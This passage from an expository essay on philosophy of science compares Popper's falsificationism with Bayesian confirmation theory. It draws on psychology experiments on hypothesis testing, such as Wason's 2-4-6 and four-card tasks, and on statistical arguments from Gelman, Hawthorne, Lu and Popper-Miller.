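Improbable results also occur when the law is true, so a scientist who follows the rule will reject some true laws. Suppose that statisticians test 1,000 such laws at the 5% level, that 900 of them are true, and that the tests detect 80% of the false ones. They will reject 80 false laws and about 45 true ones, so more than a third of their refutations will be mistaken. A correctly reported white raven cannot mistakenly refute the law that all ravens are black in this way. Popper's demand for a reproducible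 effect considerably reduces the problem, since two independent tests at the 5% level would both reject a given true law only once in 400 cases.

A stricter threshold guards against chance but not against other sources of error. The 60-nanosecond discrepancy that OPERA reported was six times the stated uncertainty. Chance alone would produce a deviation that large less than once in 100 million trials, but this one came from a different kind of error.

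Whether an improbable result counts against a hypothesis also depends on the alternative. Suppose that 1,000 tosses produce 532 heads. This falls just inside the range for rejection, so under the 5% rule we reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair. If the alternative is that the coin's true share of heads is 53.2%, the result favours that alternative by nearly 8 to 1. But if the alternative spreads its probability evenly over every share from 0 to 1, as in the earlier comparison of coins, the same result favours the fair coin by about 3 to 1, because 532 heads are improbable if the coin is fair but even more improbable under that alternative.

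## How people weigh counterexamples

Bacon complained that favourable cases move people more than they should. Psychology experiments since 1960 support him only in part. When people choose which cases to examine, most pick ones they expect to fit their hypothesis. This sometimes keeps them from finding a counterexample, but it can also be the fastest way to find one. When people do see counterexamples, they often give them a good deal of weight.

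### The 2-4-6 task

*On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) describes an experiment with 29 psychology students in London. Wason told them that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. Each student wrote down further sets of three numbers, with a reason for each set, and Wason said whether each set fitted the rule. He asked the students to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

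The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Six students got it right on their first attempt, 22 announced a wrong rule, most often "numbers that increase by two", and one never announced a rule. Of the 22, ten got it right on their second attempt, nine announced at least one more wrong rule, and three announced no more rules.

One 19-year-old tried the triples 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. After hearing that this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. Her next two rules restated nearly the same idea. She found the right rule on her fifth attempt, after trying 1-4-9.

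Students whose first proposed rule was right had tried eight triples on average, compared with 3.7 for those whose first rule was wrong. They had also tried many more triples that conflicted with the reasons they had given. The ratio of conflicting to agreeing triples averaged 1.79 in the first group and 0.24 in the second. After hearing that a rule was wrong, students still chose a next triple that fitted it in 16 of 31 cases.

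Wason thought that most of the students were relying on what Bacon had called induction by simple enumeration, and that the task required Popper's willingness to refute one's own ideas. But the students did not simply ignore counterexamples. To say that the rule is "numbers that increase by two" is to assert two strict laws:

- All triples that increase by two fit the rule.
- All triples that fit the rule increase by two.

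The students repeatedly tested the first law, which is true, and no test could have found an exception to it. They hardly tested the second law, which is false because 2 4 7 is a counterexample.

Choosing triples at random would have served them better. About one in six random triples from a large range of numbers is in increasing order, and very few of those increase by exactly two, so four random triples would have had a slightly better than even chance of refuting "numbers that increase by two".

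### When a positive test can refute

Another student tried 99 101 103, "to test the progression of two theory, using odd numbers". She was looking for evidence against her rule, and she would have found it if the true rule had been "consecutive even numbers". Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a *positive test*, which examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will have the property in question. A negative test examines a case that the hypothesis predicts will lack it. They argue that people generally use positive tests, and that psychologists had mistaken this habit for a wish to have one's beliefs confirmed.

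Which kind of test can refute a hypothesis depends on how it is related to the truth. For the hypothesis "numbers that increase by two", the possibilities include these:

| True rule | The hypothesis is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Too narrow | None | 2 4 7 fits |
| Three even numbers | Partly right | 1 3 5 does not fit | 4 6 2 fits |
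| Consecutive even numbers | Too broad | 1 3 5 does not fit | None |
| Numbers that increase by two | Right | None | None |

(If the hypothesis and the true rule had no triples in common, the first positive test would refute the hypothesis. That could not happen here, because 2 4 6 fits both.)

Wason deliberately set up the first situation, in which only negative tests help. In the third, someone who tried only triples that did not increase by two would never discover her mistake, however hard she tried to prove herself wrong. Popper's advice to seek refutations therefore doesn't tell an investigator which cases to examine.

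Someone testing a hypothesis usually can't know in advance which situation she is in, but she may know roughly how common the property is. Suppose that 100 people in a population of 10,000 have a disease, and that a doctor's hypothesis also picks out 100 people, 60 of them correctly. It wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 patients. If the doctor does positive tests, which means examining people the hypothesis picks out, 40% of those people will be counterexamples. If she examines the others, only 40 in 9,900 will be, or 0.4%. A positive test is 99 times as likely to find a counterexample because the 40 healthy people are in a much smaller group than the 40 missed patients.

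If a hypothesis covers as many cases as the property does, and a fraction p of all cases have the property, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative one to find a counterexample. Positive tests are therefore more likely to find one whenever p is below a half. Klayman and Ha think that most hypotheses people care about concern minorities, such as people with schizophrenia. The formula doesn't apply to the 2-4-6 task, because "numbers that increase by two" covers far fewer triples than the true rule does.

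Positive tests of this kind find only people the hypothesis wrongly includes. To find the patients it misses, the doctor can start from known patients and check whether the hypothesis picks them out. In the example, 40% of these patients will be counterexamples too. Klayman and Ha count this as a second form of positive testing. Meteorologists use both forms when they visit places where they expect tornadoes and places where tornadoes have struck. Wason's students could not use the second form because he gave them no further examples of triples that fitted his rule.

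Sometimes only the first form is possible. A university that admits only the applicants it expects to do well finds out which of them fail, but not which of the rejected applicants would have succeeded. If it tightens its criteria after every failure, they may become far too strict without anyone noticing. That matters less if the university would much rather reject a good applicant than admit a bad one. Doctors trying to contain an infectious disease have the opposite priority, so they need to look for cases among people who tested negative.

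The habit of positive testing can lead people to counterexamples if Wason's task is described differently. In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues told people that every triple was either a "DAX" or a "MED", instead of saying that it did or did not fit the rule. DAX triples were increasing numbers, and MED triples were all the others. People made even fewer negative tests than usual but solved the problem much more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and ran positive tests of both. A positive test of MED is also a negative test of DAX, so they found counterexamples without having to look for evidence against either rule.

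Klayman and Ha extend their analysis to cases where even the best possible rule makes some mistakes. They advise choosing the kind of test whose expected failure rate is furthest above the unavoidable rate. This again favours positive tests when the property is rare and the hypothesis applies to about as many cases as the property does, provided the unavoidable rates are similar for positive and negative tests.

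### The four cards

Wason's other well-known experiment, the selection task of 1966, concerns a single strict law. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are asked which cards they would turn over to find out whether this statement is true: if the front of a card shows a vowel, the number on the back is even.

Only a vowel with an odd number would refute the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, so the right choice is E and 7. Turning over the 4 can't refute the rule, which allows consonants to have even numbers. When Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird pooled four experiments in 1970, only 5 of 128 people had chosen just E and 7. Another 59 had chosen E and 4, and 42 E alone.

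The habit of positive testing would produce these choices, because E is a case to which the law applies and 4 is a case that has the predicted property. Klayman and Ha add that "if" is ambiguous in ordinary speech and often suggests "if and only if". That may explain why people choose the 4, but their answer would still be wrong, since any of the four cards could refute the "if and only if" version.

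The 7 card corresponds to a non-black thing that might be a raven. Checking non-black things for ravens is impractical, but checking the 7 only requires turning over one card. People seem to apply a habit that suits large populations to a task with only four cards, and so they miss a possible counterexample.

People do much better with some familiar rules. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida the rule "if a person is drinking beer, then the person must be over 19". Nearly three-quarters of them correctly chose to check the beer drinker and the underage person. But the rule has to be familiar to the people being tested. British subjects had done well in 1972 with a rule about the postage on sealed letters, but according to Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics*, Griggs and Cox could not reproduce that result with Americans.

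The drinking problem also involves a different kind of rule, one about what people ought to do. A 17-year-old with a beer breaks the rule but does not show that it is false. The students' success shows that they can work out where to look for violations, but it is weaker evidence that they would look for counterexamples to a strict law about ravens.

### The weights of the four counts

In these tasks people decide what to look at, whereas in other experiments they see all the cases and judge how strongly one thing goes with another. Wasserman, Dorner and Kao (1990), in *Contributions of specific cell information to judgments of interevent contingency*, asked college students whether an experimental drug affected a skin rash. The students judged patients who took the drug and improved to be the most important kind of case, followed by those who took it and did not improve, those who improved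 without it, and those who neither took it nor improved. Judgements that other students made from actual numbers implied the same order, even for students who had said that all four kinds of case mattered equally.

Perales and Shanks (2007), in *Models of covariation-based causal judgment*, compared many possible formulas for such judgements in a large meta-analysis. The best one took the difference between the amounts of confirming and disconfirming evidence. Beam (2017), in *Models of human causal learning*, repeated the comparison with the same 114 conditions from 19 experiments, and obtained these average weights for the formula:

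| Count | In the drug example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| a | Drug and improvement | 0.79 |
| c | Drug but no improvement | 0.54 |
| b | Improvement without the drug | 0.36 |
| d | Neither | 0.31 |

(Psychologists usually write b for the exceptions and c for the effect without the cause, the reverse of the letters used here.)

By these figures, a joint occurrence weighs nearly one and a half times as much as an exception, which seems to fit Bacon's complaint. One more exception can still change a judgement more than one more joint occurrence does. If people divide the weighted difference by the weighted total, the earlier sample of 200 birds, with 48 black ravens and 2 white ones, gets a score of 0.727. Another black raven raises the score by 0.0025, and another white one lowers it by 0.0107, over four times as much, because most of the evidence so far is favourable.

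The difference in weights may also come partly from the choice of formula. Beam found that a different rule predicted the judgements better, with an average squared error of 206 instead of 307. It takes the share of cases with the cause in which the effect occurred, and subtracts about 61% of the corresponding share without the cause:

**a/(a + c) − 0.61 × b/(b + d)**

(For causes that prevent something, Beam applies the same rule to the absence of the effect.) Here joint occurrences and exceptions matter only through the proportion a/(a + c), so neither has a built-in advantage, and a white raven in the sample again counts 24 times as much as a black one. On this account, people underweight what happens without the cause.

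Klayman and Ha describe an experiment by Michael Doherty and Keith Falgout in which people judged whether seeding clouds brings rain and could save records of individual days in a computer's memory. The most common choice was to save the days with seeding, whether or not it rained. The third most common was to save only the counterexamples, which were days with seeding but no rain and days with rain but no seeding. People who wanted only favourable cases would not have made either choice.

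The weights also vary with what people already believe. According to *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence for Plausible versus Implausible Causes*, people who find a cause implausible give less weight to cases where it is present, whether or not the effect occurs. Confirming instances therefore help a far-fetched hypothesis less, and counterexamples also hurt it less.

It is harder to say whether any of this is a mistake. *Multiple Methods for Examining Biased Information Use in Contingency Judgments* (Levin, Wasserman and Kao, 1993) uses the standard that all four counts should have equal weight, but that standard can mislead. Suppose that 40 of 50 plants bloom with a fertilizer and 8 of 10 bloom without it. The rate is 80% in both groups, so the fertilizer appears to make no difference. Yet equal weighting gives 42 favourable cases (the 40 that bloomed with it and the 2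 that failed without it) and only 18 unfavourable ones. And for someone who only wants to know how reliably ravens are black, the counts of things that aren't ravens (b and d) should have no weight. The right weights depend on the question and can't be found by measuring the weights people use.

### Exceptions to "if–then" statements

Many everyday rules have the form "if A, then B", for example "if the weather is nice, I'll be at the beach". In *If there are exceptions, it is still a rule*, Geiger (2007) contrasts two theories of how people understand such rules. According to the probabilistic theory, people imagine nice days and estimate how often the speaker goes to the beach on them, so a few exceptions do little to weaken the rule. According to mental model theory, people picture the possibilities the statement allows. If they can think of a nice day the speaker spent elsewhere, they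 no longer conclude from good weather that the speaker is at the beach.

The first theory treats "if A, then B" as a rule with exceptions, and the second as something much like a strict law. Oberauer and Wilhelm (2003) found in three experiments that most people take such a statement to mean that B is very probable given A, though a minority seem to understand it differently.

Geiger and Oberauer (2007), in *Reasoning with conditionals*, asked whether every kind of counterexample counts. A match may fail to light because it is damp, because the wind is strong or because the box is worn, and psychologists call these disabling conditions. When people knew how often exceptions occurred, the frequency strongly affected their belief in the statement. The number of disabling conditions affected their belief only when they did not know the frequency. That is reasonable, since the number of ways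 a rule can fail gives some indication of how often it does.

Other psychologists suspected that the form of the answer mattered. Geiger and Oberauer had asked for degrees of confidence, which may encourage people to think in degrees. Markovits, Lortie Forgues and Brunet (2012), in *More evidence for a dual-process model of conditional reasoning*, defend the view that people have two strategies, one based on probabilities and one based on counterexamples. Two years earlier the same three had given 138 students in Montreal statements about an invented planet, such as "if it thardons, the ground becomes soft", along with records of how often each had failed. Half of the students said yes or no to whether a conclusion followed logically. The rest rated their certainty from −5 to 5:

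| Exceptions | Disabling conditions | Said yes | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 1 | 39% | About 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 34% | About 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 32% | −1.5 |
| 50% | 3 | 29% | −1.5 |

The certainty ratings fell as exceptions became more common, as Geiger and Oberauer had found. The proportion of yes answers fell steeply as soon as there were any exceptions and changed little after that. Asking whether a conclusion follows seems to make people treat the statement as a strict law, which is refuted whether it fails one time in ten or one in two. People asked how certain the conclusion is seem to treat the statement as a rule that can be more or less reliable, so the two groups could answer differently without either being mistaken.

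Even the ratings fell most steeply with the first exceptions. In a second experiment, with 172 students, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.92 without exceptions, 0.69 when about 9% of cases were exceptions and 0.33 when about 49% were. Each additional percentage point of exceptions therefore lowered the average rating nearly three times as much between 0% and 9% as between 9% and 49%. If people had simply reported the proportion of successes, each point would have lowered it by the same amount. Bacon's complaint would lead one to expect the reverse, but the experimenters had counted the exceptions and put them in plain view, which Diagoras's companions had not done with the drowned.

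Reasoning skill affected only the yes-or-no answers. When about 9% of cases were exceptions, students who did well on a separate test of abstract logic accepted 23% of the conclusions, and the others accepted 54%. In the 2012 experiments, researchers then examined each person's pattern of answers and found both strategies. *Strategies in social reasoning and on disconfirming belief in false claims* (2021) describes how Émile Gagnon-St-Pierre and colleagues have since applied the distinction to reasoning about stereotypes, sexism and racism. The statistical strategy is quick and associative, while searching for counterexamples is more conscious and relies on working memory. In further experiments from Markovits's laboratory, most people who searched for counterexamples with unlimited time switched to using frequencies when they had to answer quickly.

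## Whether confirmation theory and falsificationism can be reconciled

The people in Markovits's experiments could use frequencies for one question and counterexamples for another without contradicting themselves. Philosophers have hoped to combine confirmation theory and falsificationism in a similar way. Whether they can depends on what Bayesians and followers of Popper are supposed to agree about. The two sides agree on most *verdicts*, meaning which hypotheses to drop after a given result. They also agree on much of the *method*, meaning which tests to run and what to do after a failure. But they disagree about as much as they did in 1934 on *justification*, meaning whether a good record gives anyone a reason to believe a hypothesis or rely on it.

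### Refutation as a limiting case

Bayes' rule accounts for refutation, since a result that a law rules out reduces the law's probability to 0. Hawthorne writes in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that the hypothesis's degree of confirmation then "crashes to 0". Colin Howson and Peter Urbach also treat refutation this way in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989), as the extreme end of a scale that includes weaker evidence.

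Kuipers (1999), in *Quantitative Confirmation, and Its Qualitative Consequences*, maps the possibilities onto a square, with P(E | H) along one side and P(E | not-H) along the other. Ordinary evidence falls somewhere inside, and the four edges are the extreme cases:

| Edge | What E does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P(E \| H) = 0 | Refutes H | A white raven, for "all ravens are black" |
| P(E \| not-H) = 0 | Verifies H | A white raven, for "some raven is not black" |
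| P(E \| H) = 1 | Fulfils a prediction of H | A raven turns out black, for "all ravens are black" |
| P(E \| not-H) = 1 | Fulfils a prediction of not-H | A raven turns out black, for "some raven is not black" |

Popper's asymmetry between refuting and verifying comes from the kind of evidence people can get, not from Bayes' rule, since the two are symmetric on this square. No finite number of black ravens can verify a strict law about an open-ended population.

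Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and artificial intelligence, popularised the limiting-case argument in his online tutorial *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes' Theorem*. He also explains why confirmation cannot be as decisive as falsification. If a theory makes a result nearly certain and the result does not appear, that is very strong evidence against the theory. If the result does appear, some other theory may have made it nearly certain too. For the result to be as decisive in the theory's favour, we would have to know that it was almost impossible on every alternative, and nobody can survey them all.

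That explanation is right, but it also applies to refutation, except when the theory gives the result a probability of exactly 0. Suppose a theory gives a result a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the result occurs. If the alternatives also give it 1 in 1,000, the theory's probability doesn't change. If the theory gives it 0 instead, the theory's probability falls to 0, as long as the result was possible on some alternative with a positive probability. Impossible results therefore differ sharply from very improbable ones, but most real refutations involve very improbable results, because observers sometimes misreport what they see.

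The limiting-case argument therefore shows that a Bayesian can accept all of Popper's refutations, but not that Popper can accept the probabilities above 0 that a Bayesian gives to laws. Bayes' rule lowers the probability that all ravens are black to 0 after a white raven, and raises it after a black one unless it was already 0. Popper held that the probability of a law starts at 0, so on his view a black raven can't raise it.

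### Elimination by degrees

Hawthorne thinks the connection goes deeper, and that Bayesian induction works entirely by elimination. On his account, a true hypothesis becomes probable when the evidence lowers the probability of its rivals one by one. He supports this with a two-part theorem.

The first part covers rivals that rule something out. Suppose that, if the true hypothesis holds, each observation has a chance of at least δ of producing a result that the rival says is impossible. After m observations, the chance that at least one of them has refuted the rival is at least

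**1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ**

If one raven in a hundred is white, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of refuting "all ravens are black".

The second part covers rivals that rule nothing out. As long as the observations remain informative, the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true hypothesis will very probably fall below any level you choose. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it is fair. Any number of heads is possible under both hypotheses, but after 1,000 tosses there is a 98% chance that the results favour the true one by more than 1,000 to 1. The theorem does not depend on prior probabilities, so people who start with different opinions can expect the evidence to count against the same false rivals.

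In fact every Bayesian update involves refutation in the strict sense, if we describe the possibilities finely enough. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls the procedure "refute and rescale". The evidence removes the possibilities that contradict it, and the reasoner scales up the others until they total 1 again. Carnap's three ravens show how this works. Suppose the first raven turns out black:

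| Colours of ravens 1, 2 and 3 | Carnap's weights, before and after | Equal weights, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Black, black, black | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| Black, black, other | 1/12 → 1/6 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| Black, other, black | 1/12 → 1/6 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| Black, other, other | 1/12 → 1/6 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| Any with raven 1 not black | 1/2 → 0 | 1/2 → 0 |

Both reasoners eliminate the same possibilities and double the weight of the rest. Yet the one with Carnap's weights now gives the second raven a 2/3 chance of being black, while the one with equal weights still gives it 1/2. Only the first has learned anything about ravens she hasn't seen, and that is because of the weights she started with. Norton concludes from cases like this that Bayesians assume principles of induction rather than derive them from the probability calculus.

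Elimination also needs a list of hypotheses. To make sure that the list includes the truth, Hawthorne adds a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the others is true". The surviving hypothesis approaches certainty only if the probability of the catch-all approaches zero, but he admits that the evidence seldom has a definite probability given the catch-all. He expects the catch-all's probability to fall as scientists think of new hypotheses and move them from the catch-all to the list. Until then, he says, scientists can usually only compare hypotheses in pairs.

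Popper had anticipated this sort of argument. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he agreed that elimination may lead us to a true theory, but denied that it could establish that a theory is true, since infinitely many possibly true theories remain after any number of tests. So Hawthorne and Popper recommend nearly the same procedure, looking for results that would separate a hypothesis from its rivals, but they disagree about what surviving such tests shows. Hawthorne calls the surviving hypothesis strongly confirmed, while Popper says only that it has not failed yet.

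### Falsification against a rival

Costa thinks scientists should reject a theory only in favour of a rival, and presents Bayesian model comparison as the mathematics that Popper's philosophy lacked. But requiring a rival departs further from Popper than Costa suggests, because a verified sighting of a white raven refutes "all ravens are black" whether or not anyone has a better law.

Costa's account also brings back confirmation, which Popper wanted to keep out. Costa describes science as a series of eliminations instead of confirmations, but probabilities must add up to 1, so eliminating one theory makes at least one of its rivals more probable and thereby confirms it. The theory that gains most may still be a poor one that is only better than its rivals.

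King (2026) is much blunter, writing that "Popper was wrong" in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a survey of machines that choose experiments and revise the probabilities of hypotheses. He argues that evidence commonly raises or lowers rational confidence in a hypothesis without proving or refuting it, that some hypotheses are more plausible than others to begin with, and that a failed prediction may result from a faulty instrument or auxiliary assumption. Popper accepted the point about failed predictions but disputed the one about rational confidence, which King asserts without answering Popper's argument that nothing justifies such confidence.

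King does credit Popper with seeing the value of risky predictions. He moves closer still to Popper when he says that scientists' lists of models are generally incomplete, so a machine should keep looking for signs that its favoured model is inadequate rather than take a high posterior probability as proof that it is adequate. Comparing the listed models with each other could never produce such a sign.

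### Checking a model without a rival

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) base an account of statistics on this last piece of advice. They use Bayes' rule to fit a model to data, then try to refute the fitted model by other means.

Their main reason is that Bayes' rule can only redistribute probability among the listed hypotheses. If none of them is true, the posterior generally concentrates on whichever come closest to the truth, and these may not be close at all. Suppose a statistician considers only two possibilities for a coin, that it lands heads half the time and that it lands heads 80% of the time, when the truth is 60%. After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the likelihood ratio favours the fair coin by more than 10³⁶ to 1, so the posterior probability that the coin is fair is almost 1. But a fair coin gives 600 or more heads in 1,000 tosses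 only about once in 7 billion trials, so the tosses are strong evidence that it isn't fair.

Gelman and Shalizi use *posterior predictive checks* to catch such failures. The statistician generates many artificial data sets from the fitted model and checks whether the real data look like them. Suppose 20 tosses give ten heads followed by ten tails. A model with independent tosses and an unknown share of heads will settle on a share near one half. Nothing within the model can reveal a problem, because for any given share of heads, every order of those ten heads and ten tails is equally probable. The artificial tosses do reveal it. If the statistician started by treating all shares as equally likely, only about one artificial run in 1,900 will switch between heads and tails as rarely as the real one.

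They describe how this worked in their own research on American elections. Their first model allowed some states to be more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary, they learned that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election the improved model also failed, and they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that any of these models was true.

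Gelman had a similar experience when he studied what happens when states redraw their electoral districts. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts the advantage towards one party by a constant amount. A graph refuted this assumption before anyone had proposed an alternative, and the model that replaced it showed that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one. Gelman and Shalizi see the same pattern in physics, where Newton's theory clearly had problems by 1900, before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. On this point they side with Popper's logic, in which a theory can be refuted without a rival, over Costa's comparisons between theories.

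They also have a technical objection to comparisons, which is that the probability of a whole model can depend heavily on assumptions that hardly affect what anyone learns from it. In the earlier example of Mercury, unseen matter could have produced any shift from 0 to 100 arcseconds a century, and the measured 43 favoured general relativity by nearly 100 to 1. Widening the range to 1,000 arcseconds raises the odds to nearly 1,000 to 1, although the unseen matter would still have to produce a shift of 43.

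Refutation of this kind is easy in social science, where, Gelman and Shalizi say, every model in use is false and anyone with enough data could reject it. Unlike Popper's scientist, who hopes that a bold theory will survive, they know beforehand that the model will fail. They therefore test it to find out *how* it fails, and whether the failure would undermine the conclusions they want to draw.

Critics doubted that the checks work without rival hypotheses. The published replies listed by Gelman (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, include one by the psychologist John Kruschke, whose title maintains that such checks "can and should be Bayesian". The objection has some merit. A statistician who counts switches between heads and tails presumably suspects that the tosses are not independent, and could have included that hypothesis from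 the start. But this is much easier to see afterwards. In the study of electoral districts, the graph came first and suggested the alternative.

The proposal has support from the other side of the debate. In *Gelman at the PSA*, Mayo (2016) welcomes the arguments against treating inference as assigning probabilities to hypotheses, and regards the position as a kind of "error statistical Bayesianism".

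One advantage of the view is that it separates philosophies from techniques. Gelman, in *Induction and Deduction in Bayesian Data Analysis*, complains that the habit of pairing Bayes with induction and significance tests with Popper has kept falsificationists away from useful tools and discouraged Bayesians from checking their models. Significance tests are often not Popperian. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, Gelman describes researchers who believe that the menstrual cycle affects how women dress. They test the hypothesis that there is no correlation, which they never believed, and count its rejection as support for their own theory, which the test never put at risk. A falsificationist would have drawn a precise prediction from their theory and tested that.

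The psychologist Paul Meehl pointed out in 1967 that larger samples and better instruments make it easier to reject the hypothesis that there is no correlation at all, and so easier to find support for a vague theory. The same improvements make the test harder to pass when a researcher tests a precise prediction of her own theory.

This is the most convincing reconciliation as an agreement about method, and it requires both sides to concede something. The Bayesian gives up the idea that the posterior contains everything that can be learned from the data. The Popperian has to tolerate probabilities for hypotheses inside a model, though only as consequences of assumptions that someone will later test.

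### Content against probability

Popper also thought confirmation theorists were after the wrong thing because high probability conflicts with high content. He argued that scientists look for theories with a great deal of content, meaning theories that rule out many possibilities, and that the more a theory rules out, the less probable it is. "All ravens and all crows are black" has more content than "all ravens are black", and it cannot be more probable, since it implies the shorter statement. If scientists only wanted high probabilities, they could make predictions with very little content, such as "it will rain somewhere next year", which is almost certain to be true.

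This is a good argument against making high probability the aim of science. It is weaker against the view that evidence supports a hypothesis by *raising* its probability. If two hypotheses have prior probabilities of 25% and 5%, and both imply a result whose prior probability is 50%, observing that result raises them to 50% and 10%. Both probabilities double, so if support is measured by this ratio, the result supports the bolder hypothesis as much as the other. Kuipers reports that Popper's criticisms persuaded even Carnap that a genuine degree of confirmation should measure the increase in probability, not its final value.

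A Bayesian can also say that scientists want both content and truth, and that probability bears only on truth. Scientists may want to investigate a bold theory because it would explain so much, but they still need evidence to find out whether it is true. The Bayesian can't, however, derive a preference for boldness from the posterior alone, because if one theory implies another, no evidence can make the stronger theory more probable than the weaker.

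Kuipers argues that Popper's position is less distinctive than it looks. Popper's informal remarks often suggest that corroboration should favour the bolder of two equally successful hypotheses, but his formula favours the more probable one. According to Kuipers, Popper knew this, and in 1983 described it as one respect in which corroboration resembles probability. Kuipers concludes, as the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had in 1975, that corroboration is a variety of Bayesian confirmation, though an unusual one because a hypothesis can be corroborated even if its probability is zero.

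He is right about the formula, but Popper disagreed with the Bayesians mostly about what anyone may conclude from such a number, and the resemblance is irrelevant to that question.

### Lu's claim of compatibility

Content is also a problem for Chenguang Lu's claim that the measures F, b* and c* are compatible with Popper. All three give a rule a higher score when it has fewer counterexamples, and the easiest way to avoid counterexamples is to claim less. In the sample of 48 black ravens and 2 white ones, "ravens are black" has a c* of 0.96. "Ravens are black or white" has no counterexamples and scores the maximum of 1, although it tells us less. Popper would have objected strongly to scoring the less informative rule higher.

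Lu (2020), in *The P-T Probability Framework for Semantic Communication, Falsification, Confirmation, and Bayesian Reasoning*, values content but measures it separately from confirmation. He uses a measure of information to express how severe a test is. Each hypothesis has a logical probability, roughly the share of cases it would be true of. A statement such as "x is an adult or not an adult" is true of everyone, so its logical probability is 1 and it carries no information. Lu's information measure has a better claim to be Popperian than his confirmation measures do.

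Lu's measures and Popper's logic do not give conflicting verdicts, because the measures grade rules that allow exceptions, while the logic applies to strict laws. Counterexamples matter in both methods, although in Lu's measures a counterexample does not always count for more than a confirming instance.

Confirmation theory and falsificationism cannot agree on justification. In *Channels’ Confirmation and Predictions’ Confirmation*, Lu intends his measures for making predictions. When confirming instances outnumber counterexamples, the probability for the next case is 1/(2 − c*). For the 50 ravens this gives 96%, the share that were black. Using this figure to predict the next raven's colour treats past ravens as a guide to future ones, an inference that Popper said was neither justifiable nor necessary. Lu's claim is therefore true only in the modest sense that he shares Popper's emphasis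 on contrary cases. He rejects Popper's view that favourable cases support nothing.

### Popper and Miller's proof

Popper made his most ambitious attempt to rule out reconciliation late in his life, in the *Nature* article *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (Popper and Miller, 1983). Popper and Miller accept for the sake of argument that evidence E can raise the probability of a hypothesis H. They divide H into a part that E implies and a part that goes beyond E, and show that E never supports the second part.

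Let the support that E gives to any statement X be P(X | E) − P(X). The proof has five steps:

1. H is logically equivalent to "H or E" together with "if E, then H".
2. E implies "H or E", so observing E raises the probability of that part to 1.
3. "If E, then H" is the weakest statement that yields H when we add it to E. It has no content in common with E, since only a tautology follows from both. Popper and Miller therefore identify it as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence.
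4. The probabilities of the two parts always add up to 1 + P(H). This holds before and after the observation, so the support for H is the sum of the support for each part.
5. "If E, then H" is false only when E is true and H is false. Its probability is 1 − P(E) × P(not-H | E) beforehand and 1 − P(not-H | E) afterwards. The support it receives is therefore −P(not-H | E) × P(not-E), which is never above zero.

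The support in step 5 is negative unless E was already certain or makes H certain, so E counts against the part of H that goes beyond it. *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability* (1988) quotes Popper and Miller's conclusion that "all probabilistic support is purely deductive", and their opinion that this is completely devastating for anyone who interprets probability inductively.

The algebra is correct. Most of the dispute that matters is about step 3. Let H be "all three ravens are black" and E "raven 1 is black", with the two sets of weights from before:

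| Statement | Carnap's weights, before and after | Equal weights, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All three ravens are black | 1/4 → 1/2 | 1/8 → 1/4 |
| If raven 1 is black, all three are | 3/4 → 1/2 | 5/8 → 1/4 |
| Ravens 2 and 3 are black | 1/3 → 1/2 | 1/4 → 1/4 |

The conditional falls in both columns, as the proof requires. But the columns differ in the last row, which is what most people have in mind when they ask whether the first raven tells us anything about the others. With Carnap's weights, seeing a black raven makes it more probable that the two unseen ravens are black, while with equal weights it makes no difference. Popper and Miller's result holds whether or not the reasoner learns from experience, so it can hardly show that nobody does.

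They could answer that "ravens 2 and 3 are black" does not go wholly beyond the evidence E, because it shares a consequence with E, namely "raven 1 is black, or ravens 2 and 3 are". By this standard, a statement goes wholly beyond E only if it is true in every case where E is false. "If raven 1 is black, all three are" meets the standard because it is automatically true whenever raven 1 is not black. Seeing that raven 1 is black rules out those cases, so the conditional becomes less probable whether or not ravens resemble one another.

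Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* makes the general point that the proof is only as good as its definition of the content that exceeds the evidence. Popper and Miller replied to critics that this was "a problem for those who believe in induction, not for us". Kuipers grants that a satisfactory general definition is hard to find. Still, one doesn't need a general definition to see that two unobserved ravens lie beyond the observation of a third. (*Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument* (1989) attacks the other half of the division, the account of the part that the evidence implies.)

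### Relying on a theory that has passed its tests

If the proof fails, a Bayesian is free to let instances support predictions. That doesn't give her a good reason to do so, but she can also ask Popper what reason he has to rely on one prediction over another. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon pressed this question for years, most fully in his article *Rational Prediction* (1981). Engineers use theories to decide how thick to make a beam. Popper says that a theory's corroboration measures only how it has done in past tests and implies nothing about how it will do in future. Why, Salmon asks, should the engineer then prefer a well-corroborated theory to an untested one, or to a fortune-teller? If corroboration does give her a reason, then it supports predictions about unobserved cases, and Popper is relying on the induction he rejected.

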